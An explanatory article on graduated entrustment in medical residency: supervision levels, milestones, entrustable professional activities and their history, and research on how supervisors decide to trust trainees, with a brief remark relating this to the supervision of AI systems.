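# Graduated entrustment in medical training, and whether it can guide the supervision of AI systems

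## How does a doctor in training come to work alone?

Graduated entrustment means giving doctors in training their independence in stages. A beginner treats patients with a qualified doctor in the room. Later, that doctor is available if called, and later still only reviews the work afterwards. Eventually the trainee works alone and supervises others. Most countries train doctors in some such way, because trainees have to treat patients to learn medicine and a decent hospital won't leave its patients to unsupervised learners.

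Many of the terms are American. A resident is a doctor who has finished medical school and is training in a specialty, such as surgery or pediatrics, under supervision. An attending is the fully qualified doctor who supervises residents and is responsible for the patient's care. A program director runs each residency program, and a private body, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), accredits it. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), in force since July 1, apply across the specialties and treat "graded authority and responsibility" as a core tenet.

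### From medical school to independent practice

A student who wants to become a general surgeon spends four years in medical school after college. She spends the later years mostly on hospital wards, where she may examine patients and propose a treatment but cannot order it on her own authority. The school's faculty decides whether she graduates. She also takes a three-part national licensing exam, usually completing the first two parts before she leaves school. Her degree makes her a doctor but does not yet let her practice alone.

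In her final year of medical school, a student applies to residency programs. She and the programs rank each other, and a national matching scheme assigns her to one. Her first year there is the internship. Including that year, general surgery takes five years, internal medicine three and neurosurgery seven. At least once a year, the program must judge whether she is ready for the next year. At the end, the program director must verify that she has shown the knowledge, skills and behavior needed to practice without supervision.

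A resident gets her license from a state medical board. Most states require the third part of the licensing examination and between one and three years of residency, so many residents hold a full license well before they finish training. ACGME forbids first-year residents to moonlight, that is, to take extra paid medical work on top of their training, but allows it later if the hours count toward the weekly limit. With her program's permission, a fully licensed senior resident may treat patients on her own judgment in a small emergency department on Saturday and still need an attending beside her for an operation on Monday.

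After residency, she takes a written exam and then an oral exam given by a specialty board, in her case the American Board of Surgery. The law doesn't require certification, but many hospitals and insurers expect it. ACGME also uses the results to judge residency programs. If a board gives its exam every year, a program's first-time pass rate over three years must either be above the bottom 5 percent of programs in the specialty or reach 80 percent. Finally, a hospital grants her privileges, which are permission to perform specific procedures there, and an attending no longer has to be in the building when she operates.

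So a school, a program, a state, a board and a hospital each have a say in whether she can work alone. Only the program's attendings have watched her treat patients for years. The state and the board rely on examinations and the program's report, and the hospital relies largely on the program, the state and the board. If the attendings misjudge her, the later checks are unlikely to catch the mistake.

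### How a program decides how much supervision a resident needs

The ACGME distinguishes three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the supervising doctor is physically present for the key portions of the encounter or, where the specialty permits it, follows it live over a telecommunication link. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is not present or watching but is immediately available to advise and can step in directly. Under oversight, the supervisor reviews the case and gives feedback after the care is over. People sometimes use "indirect supervision" more loosely to include oversight. The supervisor is usually an attending, though senior residents also supervise junior ones.

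First-year residents must begin under direct supervision. After that, the level of supervision depends as much on the task and the patient as on the resident's seniority. The same third-year resident may drain an abscess and have the attending read her note later, admit a patient with belly pain while the attending can be reached if needed, and operate that evening with the attending across the table. The ACGME expects supervision to loosen as a resident gains experience, even for the same condition, but accepts that it may tighten when a case is complicated or urgent, or when the patient is at particular risk.

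The attending makes these decisions case by case, delegating parts of care according to the patient's needs and the resident's skill. The program director must evaluate each resident's abilities against specific criteria. The program must define when a supervisor has to be physically present and which events require a resident to call one, and residents must know the limits of their own authority. ACGME also wants an attending and a resident to work together long enough for the attending to judge the resident's abilities. But it largely leaves specialties and programs to decide what evidence a resident needs to move to the next level. Schnapp, Caretta-Weyer and colleagues (2019), in *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators*, observed that programs had no clear set of resources for implementing graduated responsibility.

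Programs track residents' longer-term progress with milestones, which they use to report each resident's competence twice a year. Each specialty has its own set, grouped under six headings that include patient care, medical knowledge and professionalism, and each milestone has five levels. In history-taking, for example, a resident at the lowest level needs guidance with common complaints, while one at the upper levels can get a reliable history even in a difficult case. Level four is the usual target for graduation, but it is not a requirement.

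A clinical competency committee places residents on these ladders. ACGME requires the committee to include at least three program faculty members. Other health professionals who know the residents well may join, but the program's administrative coordinator may not vote. At least twice a year, the committee reviews every resident's evaluations, determines their progress on the milestones and advises the program director, who makes the final decision on promotion. The evaluations must come from several kinds of people, including faculty, peers, patients and the resident herself. Committee members may well have worked with the resident, but the committee works from what other people wrote down and cannot easily correct for what they left out.

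ACGME posted a proposed revision of its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) for comment on September 8 and proposes to bring it into force in July 2028. The revision would keep the three levels but require each program to have a written policy on how it assesses readiness for "conditional independence", ACGME's term for responsibility that grows under defined oversight. ACGME would also expect at least 90 percent of eligible graduates to gain board certification within seven years.

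### From Halsted's pyramid to competency-based education

For much of the nineteenth century, an American who wanted to be a surgeon learned what he could by attaching himself to an older one or, if he had money, went to Europe. William Halsted was one of those who went to Europe. According to an American College of Surgeons account of his life, he became acting surgeon at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore when it opened in 1889. He built a residency there on the German model. *The Churchill “Rectangular” Residency Program Transformed Surgical Education* (Delman and Lovasik, 2026) describes it as a strict pyramid. Eight interns entered each year with a promise of one year's work. Four went on to a second year, and one eventually became chief resident, a post with no fixed term. Halsted alone decided who advanced and when a man was ready to leave. He graduated 17 chief residents, 11 of whom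 founded similar programs elsewhere.

It is unclear how much of the gradual handover of responsibility Halsted designed. He had become addicted to cocaine while experimenting with it as a local anesthetic, and then to morphine, and he would disappear for months at a time. His residents took over more and more of the operating and teaching, "deliberately planned or otherwise", according to an article in Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities. The later careers of his chief residents don't prove much about the method either, because the program kept only one entrant in eight, and graduates selected that strictly would make it look good whatever it taught them.

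The pyramid's plainest fault was that some trainees who did not reach the top went home and operated with as little as a year of surgical training. In the 1930s the new American Board of Surgery began to require at least three years of training after internship, and the American College of Surgeons inspected 270 hospitals and rejected half of them. Edward Churchill, a chief of surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital, remarked in 1940 that "half a surgical training is about as useful as half a billiard ball." He had already proposed a "rectangular" residency, which would take four trainees a year instead of six and train all four for five years, with increasing responsibility. The war delayed it, and the class that entered in 1946 was the first to go through the whole course. According to Delman and Lovasik, the Halsted system was nearly obsolete soon afterwards. Sealy (1999), in *Halsted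 is dead*, argues that the pyramid was never widely used. He thought that Halsted's principles of education had survived, but that the most important of them, graduated responsibility, was by then being lost.

The rectangular system guarantees every resident a place for a fixed term, so years served can stand in for a judgment of ability. Churchill foresaw this and called a frozen five-year curriculum "unthinkable", but fixed terms became the norm. Competency-based education tries to restore that judgment by defining the end of training as a list of things a doctor can do. ACGME settled on its six competency headings around the turn of the century and introduced milestones from 2013. The American Board of Surgery followed in July 2023 with entrustable professional activities, which are units of clinical work that a supervisor can hand to a trainee who has shown the competence for them. *Paradigms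 to facilitate autonomy in resident education* (Sellers, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes how, over the same decades, worries about patient safety, new billing regulations and limits on working hours led to closer direct supervision of surgical residents. These residents felt they had less independence while formal methods for granting it were being introduced.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and the Netherlands

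British graduates spend two years in a Foundation Programme, rotating through several fields before choosing a specialty. The General Medical Council, the national regulator, registers them provisionally for the first year and fully after it. Specialty training then takes about three years for general practice and often eight for surgery, and a panel reviews each trainee every year. When training ends, the regulator, rather than a private board, adds the new specialist to its register. This normally makes the doctor eligible for a post as a consultant, the British counterpart of the attending.

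Canadian graduates go straight into residency, as Americans do, but since 2017 the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada, which certifies specialists, has been moving its specialties to a four-stage residency. A competence committee in each program recommends when a resident should move to the next stage.

Dutch students enter medicine from secondary school and study for six years. They can then register as doctors and take hospital posts outside any training program, where specialists still supervise them. Many work this way for some years while they compete for a training place. Dutch educators were also early to entrust trainees with defined tasks one by one. Sellers and colleagues mention a set of 45 entrustable activities for anesthesiology alone.

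### Patients today and patients tomorrow

All these systems must balance the safety of a trainee's current patients, who are safer if the trainee does less, against the safety of future patients, who are safer if the trainee has done more. ACGME lists both among the principles of residency. Suppose a man comes in with a burst appendix. The attending would operate faster than the resident and probably better, but if she does the operation, the resident's future patients will get a surgeon who has done one operation fewer.

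An attending is under more pressure to protect the patient on the table than the patient the trainee will later treat alone. The current patient has a family and perhaps a lawyer, and the attending is responsible for him, while nobody yet knows who the later patient will be. We would therefore expect careful attendings to do too much of the work themselves, although fatigue and a full waiting room encourage them to delegate.

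Some supervisors give trainees too little independence, and others give too much. Wiese, Kilty and Bennett (2018), in *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, reviewed 90 studies of how trainees and senior doctors work together. They found that trainees who were micromanaged took little part in care, felt frustrated and undervalued, and were poorly prepared for independent practice. Trainees whose supervisors left them almost entirely alone were overwhelmed and practiced unsafely. Intermediate styles could support growing independence, but they take time, and in a 2016 British survey cited in the review, one in three supervisors reported not having enough time for teaching. Because 67 of the 90 studies were qualitative, the review is a better guide to how doctors experience supervision than to how many patients either extreme has harmed.

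Chen, Ladenheim and colleagues (2024), in *Graded autonomy and grounded self-determination in health professions education*, likewise hold that too much supervision and too little can each damage both safety and learning. If they are right, safety and learning conflict only at intermediate levels of supervision, and a hospital at either extreme could improve both at once. Where the conflict begins and ends is an empirical question. So are the dilemma's two assumptions, that letting residents operate puts patients at risk and that more practice makes residents better. A resident with an attending beside her may endanger no one, and an extra hundred operations may teach her little if nobody tells her what she did wrong.

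People who think about supervising capable AI systems look to medical residency because they face a similar decision. A system loses most of its usefulness if people check everything it does, but leaving it unchecked risks harm, so they want a way to give it more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. Residency programs have done this with doctors in training for more than a century, with written levels of supervision, people who answer for each decision, and a long record of misjudging how much freedom to give.

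## What is an entrustable professional activity, and how is trust recorded?

American programs rate residents under headings such as medical knowledge and professionalism. These ratings describe the resident in general, but an attending has to decide whether to trust the resident with a particular piece of work. If she is deciding at ten at night whether to go home and leave a resident to admit a child with asthma, a "good" for professionalism and a "fair" for medical knowledge aren't enough to go on.

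In 2005 Olle ten Cate, who studies medical education at University Medical Center Utrecht, proposed that programs judge the work instead. He coined "entrustable" to describe a task that a supervisor can sensibly hand over, and called such tasks entrustable professional activities, or EPAs. In *When I say … entrustability* (2019), he questioned using the word for anything other than an activity.

Educators had tried to make the broad headings usable by dividing them into key, core and enabling competencies. According to *Competency-Based Postgraduate Medical Education*, the longer lists became theoretical and disconnected from practice. Many tasks, for example, require ethical conduct toward patients, which a program can't easily measure or tick off. *Entrustable Professional Activities In Undergraduate Medical Education* (Chen, van den Broek and ten Cate, 2015) describes a related worry that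 a trainee may master every ability on the list and still fail to combine them for a real patient.

An EPA must be a unit of work that a supervisor can eventually hand over completely. Ten Cate and Taylor, in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, accept units as small as a student nurse taking a temperature and as large as running an inpatient service, though in practice most EPAs are fairly broad. Taking a temperature counts because the reading goes into the record and nobody checks it again. Even if ranking possible diagnoses is a good exercise for a medical student, it isn't an EPA if a supervisor always reviews the ranking before anyone acts on it.

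Each EPA draws on several competencies, which other EPAs may also require. In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), ten Cate names technical skill, collaboration and communication as the main competencies for a lumbar puncture in a child, in which the doctor draws fluid from the spine with a needle. A program can keep rating those competencies with milestones and decide separately whether a resident may do the puncture alone. That decision combines a judgment of the resident's ability with permission to act, and whoever makes it accepts some risk to the patient.

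### Writing an EPA down

A title such as "Managing patients with cataract" leaves a lot open. Ten Cate and Taylor recommend eight parts for a full description:

1. the title;
2. what the activity includes and excludes;
3. the risks if someone does it badly;
4. the competencies it draws on most;
5. the knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience a trainee needs;
6. the sources of information for judging her;
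7. the level of supervision she should have reached at each stage of training;
8. the time after which the permission lapses if she doesn't practice.

They added the risks to an earlier version because supervisors facing a hard decision tend to think of the trainee's career and forget her future patients. For cataract surgery, the risks include a torn lens capsule, a detached retina, patient anxiety and needless expense. A supervisor can use the list of risks in an entrustment-based discussion, a structured conversation covering four questions: whether the trainee knows what to do, whether she has the background knowledge, whether she is aware of the risks, and what she would do if the patient or the findings were unusual.

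How much evidence a program should collect depends on the activity and on local rules. At Utrecht, a medical student needs two recent satisfactory discussions and two recent satisfactory observations for most of the smaller activities within an EPA. The number of procedures a trainee has done can be a misleading measure. A common rule of thumb allowed gastroenterology trainees to work independently after 140 supervised colonoscopies, but in a study that ten Cate and Taylor cite, trainees needed 500 before all of them reached a 90 percent success rate. Ten Cate and Taylor want committees to treat numbers as guidelines, and they have seen several programs do harm by calculating competence from them.

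The expiry date exists because skills fade. Surgery program directors have noticed marked decay in the skills of residents who return from a research fellowship, which usually lasts one to three years. A school can set the date, but only a hospital or regulator can stop a graduate from resuming an activity after a long gap.

Other limits apply even if nobody writes them down. An obstetrics resident trusted with complicated deliveries at a general hospital may still need closer supervision for a while after moving to a referral center that sees only the hardest cases.

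### Five levels of supervision

Once a program has defined the activity, it can record its trust in a trainee as a level of supervision. Ten Cate's entrustment-supervision scale has five levels. At level 1 the trainee may only watch. At level 2 she acts under direct supervision, at level 3 under indirect supervision and at level 4 unsupervised. At level 5 she may supervise others. For a resident, level 4 still means distant supervision, roughly what the ACGME calls oversight. This scale differs from the five milestone levels, which describe the resident's skill.

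Medical students rarely get past level 3, so Chen, van den Broek and ten Cate split the lower levels into finer steps and illustrated each with the example of inserting an intravenous line.

| Step | Supervision | Inserting an intravenous line |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Trainee may not yet watch | Student first learns about confidentiality and infection control |
| 1b | Trainee watches | Student watches the supervisor insert the line |
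| 2a | Trainee and supervisor work together | Supervisor points out the vein, hands over equipment and tapes the line down |
| 2b | Supervisor in the room, ready to step in | Student does it all while the supervisor watches closely |
| 3a | Supervisor close by, checks everything | Supervisor inspects the line thoroughly before anyone uses it |
| 3b | Supervisor close by, checks the main points | Supervisor takes a quick look |
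| 3c | Supervisor reachable by phone, reviews the findings | Student reports that the line is in, and the supervisor checks it only if there was a problem |
| 4 | None | Student inserts the line and starts using it without contacting the supervisor |
| 5 | Trainee supervises others | Student teaches junior students the basics |

From 3a to 3c, the supervisor is farther away and also checks less of the trainee's work. The scale has no obvious place for a supervisor who stays at home but checks everything the next morning. The finer steps have still spread to other professions. Tu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, use them for radiographers in Taiwan.

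In ad hoc entrustment, an attending chooses a supervision level for a single patient. For example, she may send a resident to admit a child and tell the resident that they will go over the case in the morning. In summative entrustment, the program decides that the resident may see all such patients on her own from now on. The clinical competency committee normally considers that decision, and ten Cate has proposed that the trainee then receive a certificate called a "statement of awarded responsibility".

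Kwan, Crampton and colleagues (2016), in *Bridging the gap*, asked 12 supervisors in a Sydney emergency department how they entrust first-year doctors with patients who have chest pain or have fallen. The supervisors agreed that they carried out both kinds of decision by varying how closely they watched the doctor, and three levels of supervision were enough for them.

### Help given and help needed

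Many of the forms that attendings fill in are retrospective, which means they record after a case how much help the trainee needed. The O-SCORE, which surgeons developed in Ottawa, is the best known. The attending rates an operation from 1 (she had to do it herself) to 5 (she did not need to be there). On the Zwisch scale, also from surgery, she records whether she mostly demonstrated, helped actively, helped passively or only supervised.

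Rekman and colleagues (2016), in *Entrustability Scales*, argued that attendings give more reliable ratings on entrustability scales than on abstract ones, because entrustability scales match how they already make decisions at work. Tavares and colleagues (2022), in *Reframing the O-SCORE as a Retrospective Supervision Scale Using Validity Theory*, accept that O-SCORE ratings have good statistical properties but object to the name "entrustability scale". An attending who writes that she had to take over is reporting what she did, and the reason may be that the resident was clumsy, the patient was bleeding, or she is a nervous teacher. Nobody can tell from that rating alone how the resident will manage the next operation. Tavares and colleagues would leave that question to a competency committee, which can combine many such ratings with other evidence.

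On a prospective scale, the attending instead recommends how much supervision the trainee should have next time. In *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ask occupational therapists how they would assign the task if they supervised the same trainee again in a similar situation. The researchers chose this wording partly so that a heavy workload or a very sick patient would affect the rating less. In *Scales, numbers, and words to support entrustment decisions about trainees*, Burch, de Graaf and colleagues (2024) describe a general move toward prospective scales.

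A program has reason to collect both retrospective and prospective ratings, but prospective ratings are harder to check. A video of the operation could show whether an attending accurately reported how much she helped. Her recommended level for next time is a prediction, so someone has to follow the resident into later cases to find out whether it was a good one.

### An example from pediatrics

American pediatricians defined 17 EPAs in 2013, including managing patients with acute, common diagnoses. The following invented case uses the parts and levels described above.

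The program's description covers children with fever, wheezing or vomiting, in the clinic, the emergency department or the ward. It excludes newborns and children with serious chronic illness. The risks include mistaking sepsis for a harmless virus, missing dehydration and miscalculating a dose for a child's weight.

In her first autumn of training, a resident examines a ten-month-old with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways, with the attending in the room. She assesses the baby's breathing correctly but forgets to ask how much he has been drinking. The attending prompts her, records the prompt, and recommends direct supervision next time, which puts the resident at level 2.

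By the following autumn, her file contains 15 observed visits with several attendings, three entrustment-based discussions, comments from nurses and parents, a review of her prescriptions, an exam result and a log of the illnesses she has seen. One attending has noted that the resident was right to phone at two in the morning about a child who was tiring. The committee looks for variety as well as quantity, since it could learn little about how she handles abdominal pain from 15 visits with wheezing infants. It recommends level 3, and the program director agrees.

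Nurses now call the resident first. She sees the child alone and starts treatment. The attending is down the corridor and examines every child before discharge. Over the next few months the attendings check only the main findings, and later they discuss most cases with her by phone.

The committee moves the resident to level 4 in her third year. She decides on her own to send a mildly dehydrated child home, and the attending reads the note that evening. When a girl with an ordinary pneumonia suddenly gets worse, the attending joins in her care. That is an ad hoc decision about one patient, and the resident stays at level 4. She may have less independence in practice than her level suggests, because billing rules like those Sellers and colleagues describe can bring the attending to the bedside anyway.

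### Adoption by the American boards

The list of 17 is out of date. The Association of Pediatric Program Directors announced a revised list of 12 in June 2025 (*Newly Revised 12 General Pediatrics Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs) Now Available*), and programs will begin reporting on them to the American Board of Pediatrics in 2028. According to *Defining the practice of the general pediatrician* (2026), the new list is meant to guide curricula, individual training plans and judgments of readiness for practice. Pediatric fellowships, the subspecialty programs that follow residency, must also adopt EPAs by 2028. *Implementing Entrustable Professional Activities in Pediatric Fellowships* (Langhan, Boyer and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than half were using them.

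Surgeons are further along in adopting EPAs. According to Sarosi, Barry and colleagues, the American Board of Surgery began exploring them in 2016. It introduced them in general surgery residencies in 2023. The board's *Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* lists 18 core activities for general surgery. The board extended the scheme to vascular surgery, pediatric surgery and complex surgical oncology in August 2025, and to surgical critical care in September. Attendings enter short ratings of single cases, which the board calls microassessments. SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal surgeons, reported that the board had collected more than 525,000 of them by October 2025, which works out to about 19,000 a month.

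Residents who finish general surgery in 2028 will be the first who must submit attested entrustment decisions on all 18 activities when they apply for certification, according to *ABMS Member Boards Embrace CBME*, published by the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS). The ABMS is an umbrella body with 24 member boards. In September 2026, it reported in *ABMS Member Boards Prepare for CBME Implementation* that two boards were preparing to use EPAs in first certification by 2028 and two more had introduced something similar. *CBME Making its Way Across the Specialties* (2026) reports that other boards are running pilots or still considering the idea.

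### Objections

An EPA can be too broad to judge. The pediatric activity in the example covers dozens of illnesses, and a resident who is safe with asthma may miss appendicitis. Taylor and colleagues (2017) developed a rubric called EQual for finding poorly defined EPAs. When Fu and colleagues applied it to their own EPA for advising families, 18 raters gave it 4.21 out of 5 overall, slightly above the cut-off of 4.07, but only 3.17 for having a clear beginning and end. Therapists give advice at every stage of a child's treatment, even in casual conversation. Fu and colleagues responded by limiting the activity to four occasions, such as after a screening or at the end of treatment.

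Dividing activities up also has a drawback. Tu and colleagues broke six EPAs into 18 smaller activities and 85 specifications, which starts to look like the lists that ten Cate wanted to get away from. Ten Cate and Taylor would use small activities for observation but make formal decisions only about whole tasks that someone could do alone. This seems right, provided the committee samples the whole range of a broad task. Programs must still decide how many whole tasks to rate. Pediatrics had used its list of 17 EPAs for years when Schumacher, Sklansky and colleagues studied how many of them a program needs to judge reliably whether a resident is ready to practice (*Use of entrustable professional activities for reliable overall entrustment decisions*, 2026).

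The ratings may also have no effect on supervision. Ten Cate, Schwartz and Chen (2020), in *Assessing Trainees and Making Entrustment Decisions*, concede that some entrustment scales have little connection with decisions about autonomy. An attending can rate a resident at level 4 after one gallbladder operation and supervise the next one just as closely. The surgery board's rule for 2028 doesn't prevent this, because it governs applications for certification at the end of training, not supervision in the operating room during the third year. The half million microassessments show that attendings fill in the form, but not whether they then give residents more autonomy.

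The best way to keep entrustment levels from being just another set of marks is to attach permissions to them, so that staff act on them. Chen, van den Broek and ten Cate describe how the Utrecht hospital lists what its students may do, such as requesting routine laboratory tests and placing urinary catheters. They also mention digital badges that nurses and other staff could consult before giving a student a task.

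The ratings must also be valid, meaning that a trainee at level 3 really is safe with the supervisor outside the room. Developers often test much less than that. Fu and colleagues examined only whether experts approved of the content of their EPA, and 16 of the 19 experts they recruited had helped to develop it.

The evidence is also weak for medical students, despite a large pilot. In 2013 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) drafted 13 core EPAs that every new resident should be able to perform without direct supervision from the first day, and it later piloted them in ten medical schools. Some of the 13 are awkward as EPAs. One is ranking diagnoses, which ten Cate and Taylor regard as a mere exercise if a supervisor always reviews the ranking. Another is giving "or" receiving a patient handover, which leaves it unclear whether a student who can do only one of these qualifies.

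A medical school can't observe the outcome it is predicting. In spring, the faculty judge that a student will be ready for indirect supervision in July, when she will usually be at another hospital, supervised by people who have never met her. The ACGME requires that hospital to start her under direct supervision whatever her school decided. A pilot within medical schools can test whether faculty can collect the evidence and agree on a rating, but not whether they were right to trust her.

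Defenders of the core EPAs can answer that the same is true of any standard for graduation, and that schools need one. Ten Cate (2014), in *Trusting Graduates to Enter Residency*, points out that medical school once prepared students for independent practice and now prepares them for further training, which calls for a new benchmark. Chen, van den Broek and ten Cate want schools and residencies to use the same scale. A residency could then compare the level a school assigned in spring with the supervision the graduate needed in autumn.

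## What makes a supervisor trust a trainee?

A supervision level records an attending's decision but not how she reached it. Attendings often decide in seconds, between other tasks, and may never put their reasons into words, so researchers have mostly had to ask them afterwards. *Understanding trust as an essential element of trainee supervision and learning* (Hauer et al., 2014) reviews this research and sorts the influences on trust into five groups: the trainee, the supervisor, the relationship between them, the task and the circumstances.

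Suppose a second-year resident phones her attending at home at night and asks to drain fluid from a patient's abdomen. The attending may consider how well the resident handles a needle, how long the two have worked together, whether the patient bleeds easily, and whether a more senior resident is on the ward. If one of the attending's own patients bled after the same procedure last month, she may drive to the hospital regardless of these factors.

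### The main studies

In *When Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?*, Sterkenburg, Barach and colleagues (2010) surveyed attending and resident anesthetists at University Medical Center Utrecht in 2008 about when an attending should entrust a resident with each of six critical tasks. They also held structured interviews. The anesthetists differed greatly about when a resident would be ready. Their reasons concerned the task, the trainee, the supervisor and the circumstances. Later researchers treated the relationship between supervisor and trainee as a separate category.

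*How Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?* (Choo, Arora and colleagues, 2014) draws on 90 interviews with internal medicine attendings and residents, recorded at the University of Chicago in 2006. The interviewer met each doctor within a week of their last night on call and asked about two or three important decisions from that night. Of the 535 remarks about trust that Choo and colleagues counted, 170 concerned the trainee, 146 the task, 120 the supervisor and 99 the hospital system, including workload and limits on residents' hours. Among the trainee's qualities, medical knowledge came up most often (39 times), followed by confidence or overconfidence (29).

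These counts show what the doctors talked about, which may differ from what mattered most to them. Many of the remarks about tasks came from residents explaining when they would call an attending, which is a different decision from an attending's decision to trust a resident. The descriptions of how attendings formed their opinions are more useful. Several attendings tested residents early. One would look up a patient's blood results before rounds, say nothing, and wait to see whether the resident mentioned a fall in hemoglobin, which can mean bleeding. If the resident didn't, the attending got more involved. Attendings often based how closely they supervised for the rest of the rotation on these first impressions. Some also trusted residents less for being absent, even when the residents had to go home because of limits on working hours.

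Santen, Wolff and colleagues (2018), in *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*, suspected that insurers' rules and the threat of lawsuits might leave American attendings less free than Dutch ones to trust trainees. They held four focus groups in a single residency program, two with attendings and two with residents, and gave the groups the names of real colleagues to compare. Attendings stepped in sooner when a patient was very ill, a procedure was risky or a family seemed likely to complain. They also considered the nurses. One attending was more willing to leave a resident with a sick patient if a good nurse was in the room, because the nurse would get help.

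The newest of these studies, *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training* (Al-Sulaiman, Heeneman and colleagues, 2026), is based on interviews with 20 family doctors in Saudi Arabia who had supervised for less than five years. These supervisors watched new trainees closely at first, whatever their credentials, and loosened supervision after seeing them work repeatedly. One performed an ultrasound on a pregnant patient, had the trainee do the next, and trusted her with the third. Supervisors found routine work easier to hand over, and one trusted trainees to examine newborns, despite the many steps involved, because they might see seven a week. Trust based on seniority could disappear quickly, as it did when a fourth-year resident asked a question that his supervisor expected from a second-year.

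The same headings recur across specialties and countries, partly because researchers reuse them. Choo and colleagues sorted their interviews under headings taken from earlier work, and Al-Sulaiman and colleagues coded theirs under the five groups from the start. Santen and colleagues built four categories from their transcripts, though they knew the literature: resident, patient, environment and faculty. The five groups are a sensible way to sort the reasons doctors give, but we can't learn from them how much each reason counts or what happens when two conflict.

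### What supervisors look for in a trainee

Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2008), in *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work*, watched supervisors at work as well as talking to them. They observed 88 members of teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine for 216 hours, held brief interviews with 65 people, and followed these with 36 longer ones. They found that supervisors looked for four things in a trainee:

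- knowledge and skill;
- awareness of her own limits, so that she stops and asks for help in time;
- conscientiousness, meaning that she reliably does what she said she would do;
- truthfulness about what she saw and did, including what she forgot.

Only the first of these is medical ability. The other three matter because an attending outside the room depends on the resident to tell her what is going on. If a resident admits he hasn't checked the patient's potassium, the attending can look it up, but if he guesses, she may treat the patient based on a number he made up. For the same reason, it may be safer to leave a patient with a mediocre resident who calls early than with a more skilled one who never calls. One attending in Chicago distrusted the judgment of residents who didn't check in.

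Supervisors cannot observe these qualities directly, so they rely on signs. Kennedy and colleagues describe two kinds, double checks and language cues. In a double check, the attending verifies part of the resident's account herself, for example by looking up a laboratory result. Language cues come from how the resident talks about the patient, above all when presenting the case. In a study by Santen and colleagues, emergency attendings took a poor presentation as a sign of poor clinical judgment and supervised more closely.

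Judging a resident by her case presentations takes little extra time, since the attending has to hear about the patient anyway. But some residents who examine patients badly speak well, and some good ones are nervous or working in a second language. Double-checking a resident's work gives better evidence, though only about what the attending thinks to check. Confidence is especially hard to interpret. Attendings in Chicago used it to gauge ability, but saw overconfidence as a warning and some uncertainty as a sign of maturity. A resident therefore has to seem sure of herself without seeming too sure, which gives her a reason to hide weaknesses. Relying on such impressions also leaves room for bias about a trainee's sex or ethnicity.

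Ten Cate and Chen later analyzed 13 publications on the qualities supervisors want in a trainee. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* identifies agency, reliability, integrity, capability and humility, whose initials spell "A RICH". Reliability means being conscientious, predictable and accountable. Integrity includes truthfulness and putting the patient first. Capability includes experience and awareness of the situation as well as knowledge and skill. Humility means recognizing limits, asking for help and accepting feedback.

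Agency, the main addition to Kennedy's four qualities, means taking initiative in work, safety, the team and one's own development. A resident without it may do everything she is told, honestly and well, but never chase a test result that nobody mentioned. Under close supervision, someone will remind her. Ten Cate and Chen want both attendings and competency committees to consider all five qualities. Their list summarizes what supervisors find important, so it cannot show that residents with these qualities treat patients more safely.

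### A theory of trust

These lists draw heavily on a 1995 model by the organizational psychologists Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017) adapted the model to medicine.

In the model, the person deciding whether to trust first judges the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular area, benevolence is goodwill toward the person doing the trusting, and integrity is adherence to principles she finds acceptable. She also has a propensity to trust, a general readiness to rely on people that Mayer and colleagues treat as a fairly stable trait. Together these determine how willing she is to trust the other person, and she weighs that willingness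 against the risk she sees in the situation. If the risk seems greater than her trust, she doesn't hand over the task. If she does hand it over, the result affects how she judges the same person next time.

The attending might therefore let the resident who phones at eleven drain one patient's abdomen but not another's, because the second patient bleeds easily. The attending trusts the resident equally in both cases.

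The qualities in the model correspond roughly to those in the medical lists:

| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Kennedy and colleagues | Ten Cate and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Knowledge and skill | Capability |
| Integrity | Truthfulness, conscientiousness | Integrity, reliability |
| Benevolence | – | Goodwill toward patients, under integrity |
| – | Awareness of limits | Humility |
| – | – | Agency |

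Ability is specific to an area, while integrity and benevolence are more general. An attending who sees a resident fumble a lumbar puncture learns little about how well he takes a history, but if she catches him inventing an examination finding, she has reason to doubt everything he reports.

Benevolence needs some adjustment for medicine, because in the original model the person who trusts is also the one who may get hurt. An attending who trusts a resident risks her reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, but the patient runs the larger risk. A resident who lets a tired attending sleep is being kind to her but may be harming the patient. One resident in the Chicago interviews said that after eleven at night, a patient had to be sicker before the resident would call the attending.

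Trust also changes as a supervisor gets to know a trainee. Holzhausen and colleagues adopt a distinction that ten Cate and others drew between presumptive, initial and grounded trust. Presumptive trust rests on credentials alone, such as a diploma or a colleague's recommendation, initial trust on first impressions, and grounded trust on long and close experience with the trainee. A formal decision to let a resident work unsupervised should require grounded trust, but an attending who meets a resident at the start of a night shift has to rely on presumptive or initial trust.

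Supervisors do not always follow this sequence in full. The Chicago attendings who used a first-night test relied on that initial trust for the whole rotation. The Saudi supervisors gave little presumptive trust, and one kept even senior newcomers close until seeing progress. Trainees there changed clinics after three months and were "new" again to the next supervisor. Al-Sulaiman and colleagues recommend rotations of at least six months.

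### Do supervisors act as they say?

Almost all this evidence consists of what supervisors remember and are willing to say. An attending who trusted a resident with a task because she wanted to go home would rather say that the resident was careful. Santen and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have felt obliged to speak favorably of entrustment.

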